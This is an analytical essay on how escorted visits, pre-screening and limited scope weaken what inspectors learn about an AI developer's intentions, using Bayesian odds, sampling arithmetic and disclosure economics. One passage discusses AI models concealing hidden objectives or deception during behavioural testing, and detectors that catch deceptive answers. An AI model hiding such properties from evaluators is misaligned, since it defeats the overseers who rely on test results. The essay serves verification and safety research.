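# Supervised visits and limited access as evidence of an AI developer's intentions

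## What supervised access is and how to weigh what it shows

Supervised access is contact between an AI developer and an outside party in which the developer's staff accompany or monitor the visitor throughout. Suppose a government sends six officials and engineers to an AI company in a rival country. The company approved the six names and the list of topics a month ago. Two escorts lead the group past a server hall behind glass to a meeting room, where the head of safety presents slides and a colleague asks the company's newest model for help building a weapon. The model refuses. Lunch is friendly. Late in the day, one visitor makes an unscheduled request for the results of a safety test that the model failed, and an escort makes a phone call and then brings her the results of one. The delegation reports to its government that the company takes safety seriously.

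The report may well be right, but it is hard to tell which of the day's events support it. A person standing next to a computer can learn almost nothing about the computation it is running without special tools, so the visit to the server hall showed only that the company has servers. The refusal showed how one model behaved in one prepared conversation, and nobody in the group could tell whether it was the model the company uses. A company with bad intentions would also have presented slides and served lunch. Only the failed test is left as possible support, because it was the one thing the company had not planned to show.

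### Verification, assurance and confidence-building

In the strict sense, verification means checking a claim in a way that would expose a breach even if the host tried to hide it. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) look only for methods that would work against states determined to conceal what they are doing. Such methods don't have to catch every breach. A sensible target, from the LessWrong forum post *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, is for the verifier to be confident that any evasion is either very likely to be detected or too small to matter.

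Any real inspection regime therefore leaves some doubt, and how much to accept is a political choice. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a ban on nuclear tests, and Washington wanted seven. Inspections mattered because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. According to War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative*, each number was a government's judgement of how much uncertainty it could accept, and neither came from a technical expert. The talks did not produce a comprehensive ban, and the treaty the two sides signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that needed intrusive checks.

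Many writers use "verification" more loosely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) applies "verification mechanism" to any process or tool that gives one party greater confidence that the other is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. A well-run tour might meet that definition. "Assurance" is a better word for what a tour can provide, meaning a justified rise in confidence that a claim is true, short of verification. Assurance differs from reassurance, a feeling that good hospitality can produce without justification.

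Confidence-building measures, by contrast, are steps that adversaries take to reduce fear of attack, mostly by making their conduct easier to predict. Cold War governments announced military exercises in advance, invited observers to them and set up hot lines. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, describes such measures as voluntary and non-binding, and observes that the American–Chinese dialogue on AI has no verification mechanism. The distinction from verification is not sharp, since some catalogues of confidence-building measures include inspections. But a hot line is useful even though it proves nothing about the people at the other end. Similarly, a delegation that comes home from an AI company with a list of phone numbers has achieved something, but it would be wrong to treat the list as evidence about the company's safety practice.

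### What the host restricts

Hosts usually impose supervision, pre-screening and limited scope together, and visitors tend to treat them as one nuisance. They block different kinds of evidence.

Supervision mainly affects what people say. Baker and colleagues count interviews and whistleblower programmes among the checks that states could use soonest, because they need no new technology. These checks can work because staff may contradict one another or decide to talk, but an employee is unlikely to do either with her manager standing beside her. Physical measurement suffers much less, since an escort does not change the number of chips in a rack.

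Pre-screening means that the host approves, before the visit, who comes, what they see and what they may ask. This gives the host time to tidy up and lets it show only its best team and exclude any engineer who would know what to look for.

Limited scope restricts the contact to agreed topics, systems or documents. The host can then hide activity without lying, for example by handing over complete and accurate records for one data centre while it trains an undeclared model in another.

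An inspector who names a building on the morning of her visit and walks through it with an escort is supervised, but the host has not pre-screened what she sees. She can check many claims better than someone who walks alone all day through a building that the host chose and prepared a month earlier. A visitor who uses all her bargaining power to get rid of the escorts may therefore be making a mistake.

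How much weight the restrictions deserve as evidence also depends on who is visiting whom. A state hosting a rival's delegation has to assume that the visitors are collecting intelligence as well as looking for breaches, and no court has authority over both states. Rival companies are in a similar but milder position. OpenAI's *Improving verifiability in AI development*, an early treatment of the subject, frames the problem as a question a developer might ask: can it check that its competitors will follow best practices rather than cut corners to gain an advantage?

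The third setting, a company and its outside evaluators, is changing fastest. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a document pledging to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, and that the companies have since agreed to hire auditors by 31 December. Some evaluators are already embedded, working inside the company for weeks or longer, which gives them closer access than any diplomat gets. Yet NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided balance of power and potential conflicts of interest between evaluators and the companies they assess. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a research meeting that the safety organisations FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety hosted in May, adds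 that evaluators often have limited resources and a limited view of how companies develop their models.

### Why nobody can yet verify the claims in full

Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the Soviet Union had to give up its SS-20 missile but could keep the SS-25, which had an identical first stage. Inspectors told the two apart by measuring their neutron signatures. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) says that an AI model's code and weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine its behaviour), by contrast, give no outside sign of what the model will do.

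Baker and colleagues say a verifier must confirm both that the host has accurately described its declared uses of computing power and that it has no undeclared ones.

There has been progress on checking declared uses. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that produces a cryptographic proof that a specific model generated a specific reply. With such a tool, the six visitors could have settled whether the model that refused to help with the weapon was the one the company serves to its customers. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), checking the proof for a reply of ordinary length takes about 17 seconds. Producing a proof takes about 72 times as much computing as running the model normally, and about 94 times as much under the heaviest load tested.

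FlashProve covers only a model's replies, so it doesn't show how the company trained the model, how much computing power it used or what else it trained along the way. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, who study cryptographic proofs as a remedy, write that no technical means of verifying training exists, so rules based on training compute rely on developers' own reports. Confidential computing, another method, uses chips that attest to the software they are running. According to the workshop summary, present versions typically cannot handle the largest models and give limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. The second weakness is a problem when the developer being checked owns the building where the chips are kept. Baker and colleagues expect that, until much more research is done, a determined state could get round both chip-based checks and external monitoring devices.

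Inspectors are the obvious stopgap while the technology for verifying AI workloads is missing. Scher and Thiergart think physical access to data centres can often substitute for it. David (in Somerville) (2026), who says he is no expert, reaches a similar view in his survey *Recent work on AI workload verification*. He writes that the technical tools "aren't ready to deploy today", and that a treaty to pause training now would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. But relying on inspectors is circular, because rivals need verification when they have little trust in each other, and advisers to the United Nations (2025) described human-led audits as needing some access and trust.

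Proof of which model is running would also not show what the model is like. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is difficult to ensure that test results reveal much about a model outside test settings.

Undeclared sites are a worse problem than declared ones. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate how large a site must be before outsiders notice it, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. If the owner isn't trying to hide it, satellites reliably find a site of about 10,000 chips, which draws about 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. A site of 100 chips fits in a shipping container. If the owner does try to hide it, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think 100,000 would be difficult to conceal and acknowledge that the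 evidence on concealment is thin. They estimate very roughly that a million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips cannot be traced. Unless a verifier can find hidden sites, it monitors only the computing power that the host chooses to show.

Rodriguez and Cox summarise the more optimistic case for a proposed international agreement called Plan A, under which each country would regulate its own companies and all the others could check. On this view, about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI sits in large data centres that governments could declare, the first monitoring hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars, and a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. This is compatible with Koopmanschap and Barten's worry, because the remaining 1% of 20.2 million chips is about 200,000, enough for a hidden site of the size they fear. The disagreement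 is over whether a project that small could do serious harm. Visits to declared sites cannot settle this, because the answer depends on how much computing power a dangerous system needs, and that amount falls as algorithms improve.

### Benign and hostile hosts

Supervised access can show what a host is doing, but a visiting delegation also wants to know what the host intends, which is harder to establish. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to overrun them, lists verifying claims about AI systems among the open technical problems. Even a complete solution would show only what the host is doing now, not what it will do once the visitor is less wary.

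Game theorists model hidden intentions by giving each player a type, a disposition that the other side cannot see. A benign host most wants both sides to hold back, and a hostile host most wants to press ahead while the visitor's side holds back. A company that sincerely believes the world will be safer if it wins the race would count as hostile in this sense, even without malice. Real hosts contain factions and change their minds, but the simplification prompts the visitor to ask, about everything she sees, what a host of the other type would have done.

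Benign and hostile hosts behave the same way for most of the tour. A benign host wants to reassure the visitor so that both sides can show restraint. A hostile host also wants to reassure the visitor, because it plans to exploit the visitor's restraint. Both will therefore provide slides and lunch. Game theorists call this pooling, and it means the host's behavior carries no information about which type it is. Behavior reveals the host's type only when the two types act differently, which is called separating.

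Most events fall somewhere in between, and the likelihood ratio measures where. It is the probability of an observation if the host is hostile, divided by its probability if the host is benign. A ratio of 1 means no information. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, gives the size of the change in belief that an observation justifies:

odds of hostile to benign after the observation = odds before × likelihood ratio

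Before the visit, the engineer who asked for the failed test thought the host was as likely to be hostile as benign, so her odds of hostility were 1 to 1. She estimates that 80 out of 100 benign hosts would produce such a result on request, and 40 out of 100 hostile ones. The ratio is 40/80, or one half, so her odds become 1 to 2, and the chance that the host is hostile falls from 50% to 33%. Counting hosts gives the same answer, because among 100 of each type, 120 would produce the result, and 40 of those 120 are hostile.

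On the same figures, 20 benign and 60 hostile hosts would have refused, so a refusal would have raised the chance of hostility to 75%. Agreement could lower that chance only because a refusal would have raised it. If 95 in 100 hosts of either type would have served lunch, the ratio for lunch is 1 and the engineer's estimate stays at 50%.

A colleague who started out 80% sure that the host was hostile should make the same adjustment. His odds go from 4 to 1 down to 2 to 1, which leaves him 67% sure. The two can agree completely about the evidence and still write opposite recommendations, so it helps if a delegation records its starting opinions separately from its ratios.

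The 80 and the 40 are guesses, since nobody has records of past hostile AI developers to count. The engineer can vary the doubtful figure and see whether her conclusion holds. If only 30 hostile hosts in 100 would have produced the failed test, her estimate drops to 27%. If 70 would have, it stays at 47%, and she has learned almost nothing from the failed test. Seventy is plausible, because a hostile host that expected the question would have prepared a harmless failure.

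## Choosing a claim that a visit can test

The engineer learned little from the failed test partly because "is this host hostile?" is too broad a question for a one-day visit. She would learn more if she chose a few narrower claims beforehand and knew what she might find on the visit that would disprove each one.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) describes verifiable claims as "sufficiently precise to be falsifiable", and adds that developers' claims are often too vague for outsiders to assess. Government commitments can be vague too. In November 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions that involve AI, but *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how this will work. An inspector visiting either country's command centres might not know what would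 count as a breach. She could test a narrower promise, for example that no strike system will fire until an officer enters a code, and that the system records whose code it was.

The delegation's finding that the company "takes safety seriously" also needs to be made specific enough to test. It might be replaced with three claims: before releasing its current model, the company tested whether the model would help someone make a nerve agent; people outside the product team ran the test; and the results went to an executive who could have stopped the release. The engineer can then ask for a date, a name and an email, and she knows which answers would count against the company.

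A precise claim can still be useless. Baker and colleagues point out that a state could confirm that a rival trained a model with fewer than some number of operations, or that the model scored below some level on a risk test, and still need a separate analysis of whether the rule addresses the original worry. Similarly, the company may have run the nerve-agent test it described, but the test may have been weak. So for each claim, the engineer should also write down what she would conclude if it were true. If she would learn little, she should save her bargaining power for something else.

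She should also leave out any claim she can check without a visit. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) excludes agreements with obvious results, such as a promise to publish a model, because they don't need a verification regime.

### Capability, conduct and intention

A claim about a developer can concern its capability (what it can build), its conduct (what it is doing or has done), or its intentions (what it would do later, perhaps with more power than it has now). For example, a company may be able to train a model that breaks into computer networks (capability), may have refused to sell that model to its country's intelligence service (conduct), and may or may not keep refusing during a war (intention).

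Claims about a company's capability, its refusal to sell and what it would do in a war need different evidence. The company can demonstrate the capability in an afternoon. Its refusal to sell will have left letters, minutes and people who remember the argument. No record in the building shows what it would do in a war, so the visitor can only infer this from conduct that a hostile company would have been less likely to choose.

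Saying that a company "takes safety seriously" implies that it knows how to test its models, that it does test them, and that it will keep testing when the results threaten a profitable release. These claims are easy to confuse. The six visitors' only evidence was the failed test, which supports the second claim for one occasion and is very weak evidence for the third.

A visitor may also make the opposite mistake and report an alarming intention after seeing an alarming capability, which a benign developer at the frontier would probably have too.

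### Positive and negative claims

According to Harack and colleagues, it is easier to prove a positive claim, that something exists or happened, than a negative claim, that something does not exist or did not happen. A state can prove a capability by using it, and they note that the established way to prove that you have nuclear weapons is to detonate one. A state can also give a credible account of what a particular team does all day. But it will find it very hard to show that no team anywhere is doing a certain kind of work. Producing its laws, and even its prosecutions under them, does not show that it isn't secretly breaking them.

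An escorted visit makes the asymmetry worse, because the host chooses what the visitor sees. This matters less for a positive claim. If the company says that it ran the nerve-agent test, it may show its best example, but that example still supports the claim. To fake one, it would have to forge records and coach several people to give consistent answers to questions they haven't heard. A company could do this, but it takes work and can go wrong. To hide evidence against a negative claim, the host only has to leave a room off the route. A company with a secret project can offer the same tour as a company without one, so the likelihood ratio for an uneventful tour is close to 1.

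Many negative claims look positive. "We test all our models before release" is a claim that no model was released untested, so a single exception makes it false. "We report every serious incident" and "we use this cluster only for medical research" work in the same way. When visitors hear words such as "all", "every" and "only", they can ask about something narrower, such as which model the developer tested last and what went wrong. "The safety team can stop a release" is also hard to test, because it describes what would happen in a situation that may never have come up. If the safety team once delayed a release, visitors can ask to see the messages from that week.

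Negative claims about a model have the same problem as negative claims about a building. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that behavioural tests are enough to show that a model has a capability, but not enough to show that it has no hidden objective or does not deceive, because a model that hides a property during testing leaves the same record as one that never had it. They call an assurance "fragile" if an independent party cannot reproduce the check or if the evidence does not support the conclusion, though a fragile claim may still be true. They accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for narrower matters, such as bias or a specific capability limit.

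Evidence from inside the model can be more informative. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which simple detectors, reading the model's internal activity, caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But the researchers had the model's weights, which outside verifiers do not get under present rules. According to Harack's *AI Verification* (2026), developers generally let evaluators only question a model and read its replies. A visit on those terms cannot determine whether the model has hidden aims.

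#### Making a negative claim smaller

Inspectors in other fields have long faced this problem, and Harack and colleagues describe their methods. Inspectors start from a declared list of sites and activities, because the list is finite and each entry could prove false. They look for omissions and contradictions in it. They also count some input that the forbidden activity would need. The more of that input the host can account for, the less is left for anything secret.

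With AI, the obvious input to count is computing power. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of proposed monitoring mechanisms in AI hardware, argues that a host that verifiably accounts for nearly all the significant work in one data centre can also claim that no significant forbidden work took place there. To see how much "nearly all" matters, suppose that an invented site has 100,000 chips and that a forbidden training run would occupy all of them for 90 days.

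- If the host accounts for 97% of the site's computing, the other 3,000 chips would need about eight years to finish the run.
- If it accounts for 90%, the remaining 10,000 chips would need about two and a half years.
- If it accounts for 97% but the run is only a tenth as large, 3,000 chips could finish it in ten months.

To let a visit test it, the claim "there is no secret project" can be narrowed to "there was no training run above this size, at this site, during this period". An escorted visitor can help by counting chips, but her count does not show what the chips were doing, and it covers only one site. Harack and colleagues add that secret chip production would make the national total wrong, although a country cannot also use the money and skilled people it puts into known factories for hidden ones.

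People are harder to account for than chips, but they are useful for a similar reason. Baker and colleagues think the value of whistleblowers depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal those accomplices are. So a claim that the host has no secret project involving thousands of staff is safer than a claim that it has none involving thirty.

### Why good conduct may not last

Suppose the engineer gets everything she asks for and correctly concludes that the company is behaving well. Her government still wants to know what the company intends. Patell and Guest's *Demonstrating Restraint* gives two reasons why present conduct is a poor guide to intentions. The paper is about the United States, but its reasoning applies to any host that may become much more powerful.

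The power shift problem is that conduct under constraint may not predict conduct without it. Customers, allies, regulators and rivals can now punish a developer or a state, so some of its restraint may be only prudence. Those penalties could shrink. States hold one another to their promises mainly because they will have to deal with one another again, and a state with an overwhelming lead might stop caring about future dealings. Patell and Guest don't think the penalties would vanish, since a country that ruled as a tyrant would lose the admiration it might have had, but they doubt that this would be enough on its own. A sacrifice made now doesn't settle the matter either, because an aggressive state with much to gain later may be as willing to make it as a restrained one.

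A visitor would learn most from how the host behaves when it believes nobody can punish it. An escorted visit instead shows her how it behaves when it knows that someone whose opinion matters is watching.

The type shift problem is that the host may change. Models of signalling usually treat a player's type as fixed, but governments and chief executives are replaced, and the same people may want different things once great power is within reach. Patell and Guest work out how much of this a rival could tolerate. Let V be what the rival would lose if the host used its advantage to overrun it, c what a preventive war would cost the rival, and p the probability that a host which is benign today has turned hostile by the time it has the advantage. Waiting costs the rival pV on average, and war costs it c. It will wait only if

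p ≤ c / V

If war would be a fifth as bad for the rival as being overrun, the rival can tolerate a 20% chance that the host turns hostile. If the chance of that is 5% a year, the total chance is about 19% after four years and 23% after five. So even a visit that left no doubt about the host's present intentions would reassure the rival for only four years. Nobody can measure these harms or the yearly chance with any confidence, and governments don't decide on war by this formula, but the calculation suggests that a visitor should put an expiry date on her findings.

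Repeated contact helps a little. *Demonstrating Restraint* treats diplomatic assurances as weak evidence because they are so easy to give, but regular meetings at least renew them, which is some evidence that the host's aims haven't changed. Lonergan makes a related case for confidence-building measures, arguing that once rivals expect certain behaviour from each other, a departure from it may give early warning. But the warning can come late. Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency, in 2023, the year after it began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

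#### Rivals who are unsure to begin with

The formula assumes that the host is certain to gain an overwhelming advantage. Patell and Guest think that reassurance would be very difficult in that case, but that the real case is likely to be easier. Rivals may doubt that AI can deliver such an advantage, that this host will be the one to get it, or that the host would want to use it against them. They may also expect the advantage to be temporary, in which case the host's restraint only has to last until they catch up. A rival with these doubts needs only enough confidence in the host that war does not look like the better choice, rather than proof.

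If the rival thinks there is only a one in four chance that the host will ever have the advantage, the average loss from waiting is a quarter of what it would be if the advantage were certain, and the tolerable chance of hostility rises from 20% to 80%. The engineer came home thinking there was a 33% chance that her host was hostile, which is well above the first limit but well below the second.

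A government that doubts AI will give anyone a decisive advantage is easier to reassure, so even a modest visit can help prevent a war. But a hostile host can also reassure it easily, and its doubts don't make the visit any more informative. If AI keeps improving, the government may later change its mind, and a visit report that once reassured it would no longer be enough.

### When one model has civilian and military uses

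Even conduct that the visitor sees clearly may be hard to interpret. Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, uses "distinguishability" to mean how easily other states can tell a technology's civilian uses from its military ones, and argues that it is low at every stage for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build other products. The chips that run climate simulations can run simulations for military planners. A model that helps doctors with diagnosis can help with battlefield triage, and one that answers customers' questions can sort intelligence reports. Converting from civilian to military use is cheap and may be quick, so the claim "this is a civilian laboratory" can be true on the day of the visit and false a month later, even if the chips have not changed.

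Rockets once posed a similar problem. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force, so the Americans asked to inspect both, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the missiles were going into hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known launch pads. American intelligence could tell them apart, and Washington stopped demanding inspections. AI shows no sign yet of a similar split between military and civilian systems.

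A visitor can still ask about the work of converting a model to military use, which is easier to establish than purpose. According to Hickey, conversion includes research for specific military applications, tests in military settings, and fitting the model to weapons and existing defence systems. Each of these involves contracts, engineers and test reports. The company's choice of partners is also partly visible, and affects how other states judge its intentions. "We have not adapted this model for the armed forces" is still a negative claim, but it concerns particular activities that somebody in the building would know about.

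Harack is more hopeful. He writes that if cryptographers and engineers can build a sufficiently secure way to run private computations and later prove what they were, a state might show that its civilian computing power serves civilian ends. But such a proof might not be enough. *Demonstrating Restraint* raises the possibility that an AI system never used for weapons work could still contribute to a scientific discovery that leads to a weapon.

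A company's intentions may also differ from its government's. The company may have no military plans but be unable to refuse its government, and rivals may not distinguish between the two. When DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players of the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the achievement as an extension of American state power, according to research that Patell and Guest cite. A foreign delegation that is satisfied with the company's intentions should say in its report that its findings cover only the company.

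### Six claims compared

Each row below assumes that the claim is false for the hostile host. But the claim may also be true of a hostile host, for instance one that runs good tests while it waits for a chance to act on its intentions. The visit then confirms the claim but reveals little about what the host wants.

| Claim | What a benign host could show | What a hostile host could also show | Can an escorted visit tell them apart? |
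|---|---|---|---|
| The developer can build a model that finds serious software flaws (capability) | The model finding flaws in code that the visitor brought | A rehearsed demonstration on code that the host chose | Yes, if the visitor supplies the code |
| It tested its current model for help with weapons before release (conduct, positive) | Dated records, the staff who ran the test, a repeat on the spot | Forged records, coached staff, a repeat on a different model | Often, if the visitor can put unexpected questions to the staff |
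| This data centre ran no undeclared large training run last year (conduct, negative, one site) | A chip count and logs that account for nearly all the computing | The same chip count, with logs of invented work | Partly: she can count the chips but needs technical tools to check the logs |
| The developer has no undisclosed project anywhere (conduct, negative, no limit) | Every declared site, and staff who know of no such project | The same sites, and staff who know of no such project | No, unless someone talks |
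| The armed forces do not use its civilian model (conduct, dual use) | Customer lists, contracts, a policy against military use | The same documents, with the military work done elsewhere | Rarely: a contradiction may turn up, but its absence means little |
| It would hold back even with a decisive lead (intention) | Promises, written policies, leaders with a record of restraint | The same promises and policies, and possibly the same leaders | No |

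## How much a view chosen by the host is worth

Whichever claim the engineer tests, she will see only part of the relevant evidence, and the value of that part depends on who picked it. She can learn more from five items she picks herself than from eighteen the host picks.

### Five projects out of twenty

Suppose an AI company has 20 research projects and has promised a foreign government that none is on a forbidden subject. A benign company has kept the promise, while a hostile one has two forbidden projects among the 20. The visiting delegation has time to inspect five, will recognise a forbidden project if it sees one, and thinks the company is as likely to be hostile as benign.

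If the visitors draw lots on the morning of the visit, the calculation is simple. Write C(n, k) for the number of different groups of k things that one can pick from n. There are C(20, 5) = 15,504 possible groups of five projects, and C(18, 5) = 8,568 of them contain neither forbidden project. So

chance of finding at least one = 1 − C(18, 5) / C(20, 5) ≈ 45%

A benign company always passes this inspection and a hostile one passes it 55% of the time. The likelihood ratio for a clean visit is therefore 0.55, which lowers a 50% suspicion of hostility to about 36%. If the visitors have time to inspect ten projects, their chance of finding a forbidden one at a hostile company is 76%, and a clean visit lowers the suspicion from 50% to 19%.

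If the company picks the five projects, a hostile company shows five of its 18 innocent ones. A benign company also shows five innocent projects, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the suspicion stays at 50%.

| Projects seen | Chance of finding a forbidden one (visitors draw lots) | Suspicion after a clean visit (visitors draw lots) | Suspicion after a clean visit (company picks) |
|---|---|---|---|
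| 5 | 45% | 36% | 50% |
| 10 | 76% | 19% | 50% |
| 15 | 95% | 5% | 50% |
| 18 | 99.5% | 0.5% | 50% |
| 19 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The last column doesn't change until the visitors see more projects than a hostile company has innocent ones. So when the host chooses what to show, the visitors should care less about how many projects they saw than about how many they missed, and whether that number is large enough to hide a violation.

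A right to withhold projects can do as much damage as a right to pick them. Suppose the company lets the visitors draw lots, but may first remove any two projects for reasons of commercial secrecy. A hostile company removes its two forbidden projects and a benign one removes two that really are sensitive, so the visitors could inspect all the remaining 18 without learning which kind of company it is. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) covers a general version of the problem, in which a sender who may drop as many observations as he likes can make the rest imitate any pattern. A right to withhold only one project is less harmful, because the hostile company still has a forbidden project among the remaining 19. If the visitors then draw five of the 19 and find nothing forbidden, the suspicion falls to 42%.

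#### What the 36% assumes

Nuclear inspectors make the same calculation. According to *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines detection probability as the chance of finding at least one defective item when there are enough defects to yield a significant quantity of nuclear material. The agency works from how many items a cheat would need to tamper with, so it doesn't have to guess how many were actually tampered with. The delegation can do the same. Finding nothing wrong in five projects lowers the suspicion only to 43% if one forbidden project would be enough to do harm, but to 16% if the work would have to be spread over five.

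The 36% figure is also correct only if the visitors recognize any forbidden project they see. If they would miss half of the ones they looked at, a clean visit again leaves their estimate at 43%. Adding an expert to the delegation may help more than adding a day.

Above all, it assumes that the list of 20 is complete. Nuclear Engineering International describes the IAEA's task as verifying both the "correctness and completeness" of what states declare, and drawing lots helps verify only correctness. If half of all hostile companies would leave their forbidden projects off the list, the suspicion after a clean visit is 44%.

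Visitors who know something about the company can do better than choosing projects at random. Suppose the engineer works out from budgets and staff lists that ten of the projects are too small to matter, and draws her five from the other ten. Her chance of finding a forbidden project rises to 78%, slightly more than if she had seen ten at random. This works only if she is right about the small projects, and a hostile company that knows how she chooses will give its forbidden projects small budgets.

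#### Why a benign host might let the visitors pick

A host that chooses what visitors see can hurt itself even if it has nothing to hide. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026) studies a different situation, in which a well-informed party proposes a policy and another party, who may be unable to judge it, accepts or rejects it. In one example, the proposer has eight policies to choose from, and the other party has a one in four chance of being able to evaluate the proposal. About 84% of proposals would benefit both parties, but only 34% pass, because someone who can't evaluate a proposal has to allow for the possibility that the proposer picked it to suit himself.

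If the proposer let chance pick the policy, the other party would always accept a policy she couldn't evaluate. His average gain would rise by about 55%, and hers would rise from 0.1 to 1.03 on the same scale. A benign AI company may be in a similar position. If it insists on choosing what visitors see, it gets less credit for its good conduct than it would if a lottery chose, unless it has secrets that a lottery might expose.

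### Why silence can be bad news

The company would presumably have shown the delegation its other projects if they reflected well on it, so perhaps the delegation should assume the worst about them. Economists call the full version of this argument unravelling, and it goes back to two papers from 1981.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller of closed boxes, each holding from 0 to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and can't lie about it, but he can be vague. If he says there are at least six apples in a box, a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, she concludes that the box is empty.

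The same thing could happen with safety tests. Suppose outsiders know that each of many companies has run the same ten tests on its model, and that every result from no passes to ten is equally common. At first, outsiders assume that a silent company passed five tests, the average. Companies with six or more passes therefore gain by publishing, and they do. The silent companies now average two and a half passes, so those with three, four or five publish as well. Then companies with two passes publish, followed by those with one. In the end, only companies that failed every test are silent, and outsiders can infer that they failed.

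Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, gets the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about his product and can conceal any of them but can't misreport them. The buyer suspects that whatever the salesman conceals is unfavourable, so the salesman does best to conceal nothing. But the buyer in this model, as Milgrom points out, can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which a visitor to an AI company can't do.

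Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only some of the data, like a delegation with time for five projects. The salesman shows his best items, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. If a company's five best projects are careless, the visitors can therefore infer that the other 15 are no better. This inference didn't help with the forbidden projects because a hostile company's five best were as innocent as a benign company's.

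For some purposes a host's best items are more informative than a random sample. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, ask whether an examiner learns more from a question picked at random or from one that the candidate picks from a larger batch. If luck follows the normal distribution, or bell curve, the examiner learns more when the candidate picks. The best of 20 bell-curve results varies only about half as much as a single result, so an examiner who knows that there were 20 can allow for the candidate's advantage and measure ability more precisely. If very lucky results are more common, as in the exponential distribution, the best of 20 is often a fluke and the examiner learns less.

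This model assumes that every answer reflects the same underlying ability. That is a fair assumption for a question such as "how good is this company's safety team?", and the engineer could reasonably ask to see the team's best test if she knew how many tests it was chosen from. It is a poor assumption for the search for forbidden projects, because the quality of 18 innocent projects has no bearing on whether two others exist.

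### Why hosts can often stay silent

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, even when releasing it wouldn't affect their firm's future earnings. One explanation is that outsiders can't tell whether the manager has the information. In *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), the sender cannot prove that she has no evidence, so a sender who has some can pretend to have none.

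Suppose there are 100 companies that could test whether their models help people make nerve agents. Thirty never run the test, 35 get a good result and publish it, and 35 get a bad result and say nothing. Of the 65 silent companies, 35 are hiding a bad result, so the chance that any one of them is doing so is about 54%. If outsiders knew that all 100 had run the test, they could be certain that every silent company had a bad result.

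A visitor can learn more from a refusal if she asks for something the host must have. A company can plausibly say that it has no results from a test that nobody required, but not that it has no payroll or electricity bills. A rule that requires companies to run a test therefore helps even if they don't have to publish the results, because they can no longer plausibly say they have none.

Other companies have the evidence and a good reason to keep it secret. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) treats both secrecy and ignorance as a cost of disclosure that only the sender knows. For a sender with no evidence, the cost is in effect infinite. For a moderate cost, suppose that when the companies with ten tests publish their results, they also give away technical details, a loss slightly smaller than the benefit of two extra passes. Companies with seven or more passes publish,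 then those with five or six, then those with four. The rest stay silent. They have between zero and three passes and average one and a half, so a company with three would gain one and a half by publishing and lose almost two. Silence is still a bad sign, but it no longer identifies the worst companies.

Bertomeu and colleagues find, however, that unravelling can still happen despite moderate disclosure costs if very bad outcomes are common enough, because senders will then accept high costs to avoid being mistaken for the worst. That might apply to AI, where the worst host is one that plans to overrun its rivals. The paper also finds that when costs are low, more uncertainty about their size makes disclosure less likely. This is another reason to include someone who understands the business, since a host will find it harder to exaggerate to her how much it needs to keep secret.

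Unravelling also requires an audience that responds a little more favourably to each extra good result. Governments often have only two choices, such as whether to sign an agreement, and *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) notes that a limited set of choices can let a sender withhold some of what they know. If a government will sign whenever it expects at least four passes out of ten, and it expects an average of five from a silent company, no company has a reason to publish its results. The argument also fails if the audience is naive, an obstacle that *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) lists alongside costs and missing evidence.

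A host can withhold dates as well as results. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) models people who hold exact observations of something that keeps changing and can pay to certify how old their observations are. Only those with fresh observations pay. By this reasoning, the engineer should assume that an undated test result is old, perhaps from a model that the company no longer uses.

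### When the host designs the test

In all these models the evidence already exists and the host decides how much of it to reveal. But an AI company often writes the safety test whose results it shows visitors. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, show that a person who designs a test can gain from it even if he has to report the result honestly and his audience knows exactly what he is doing.

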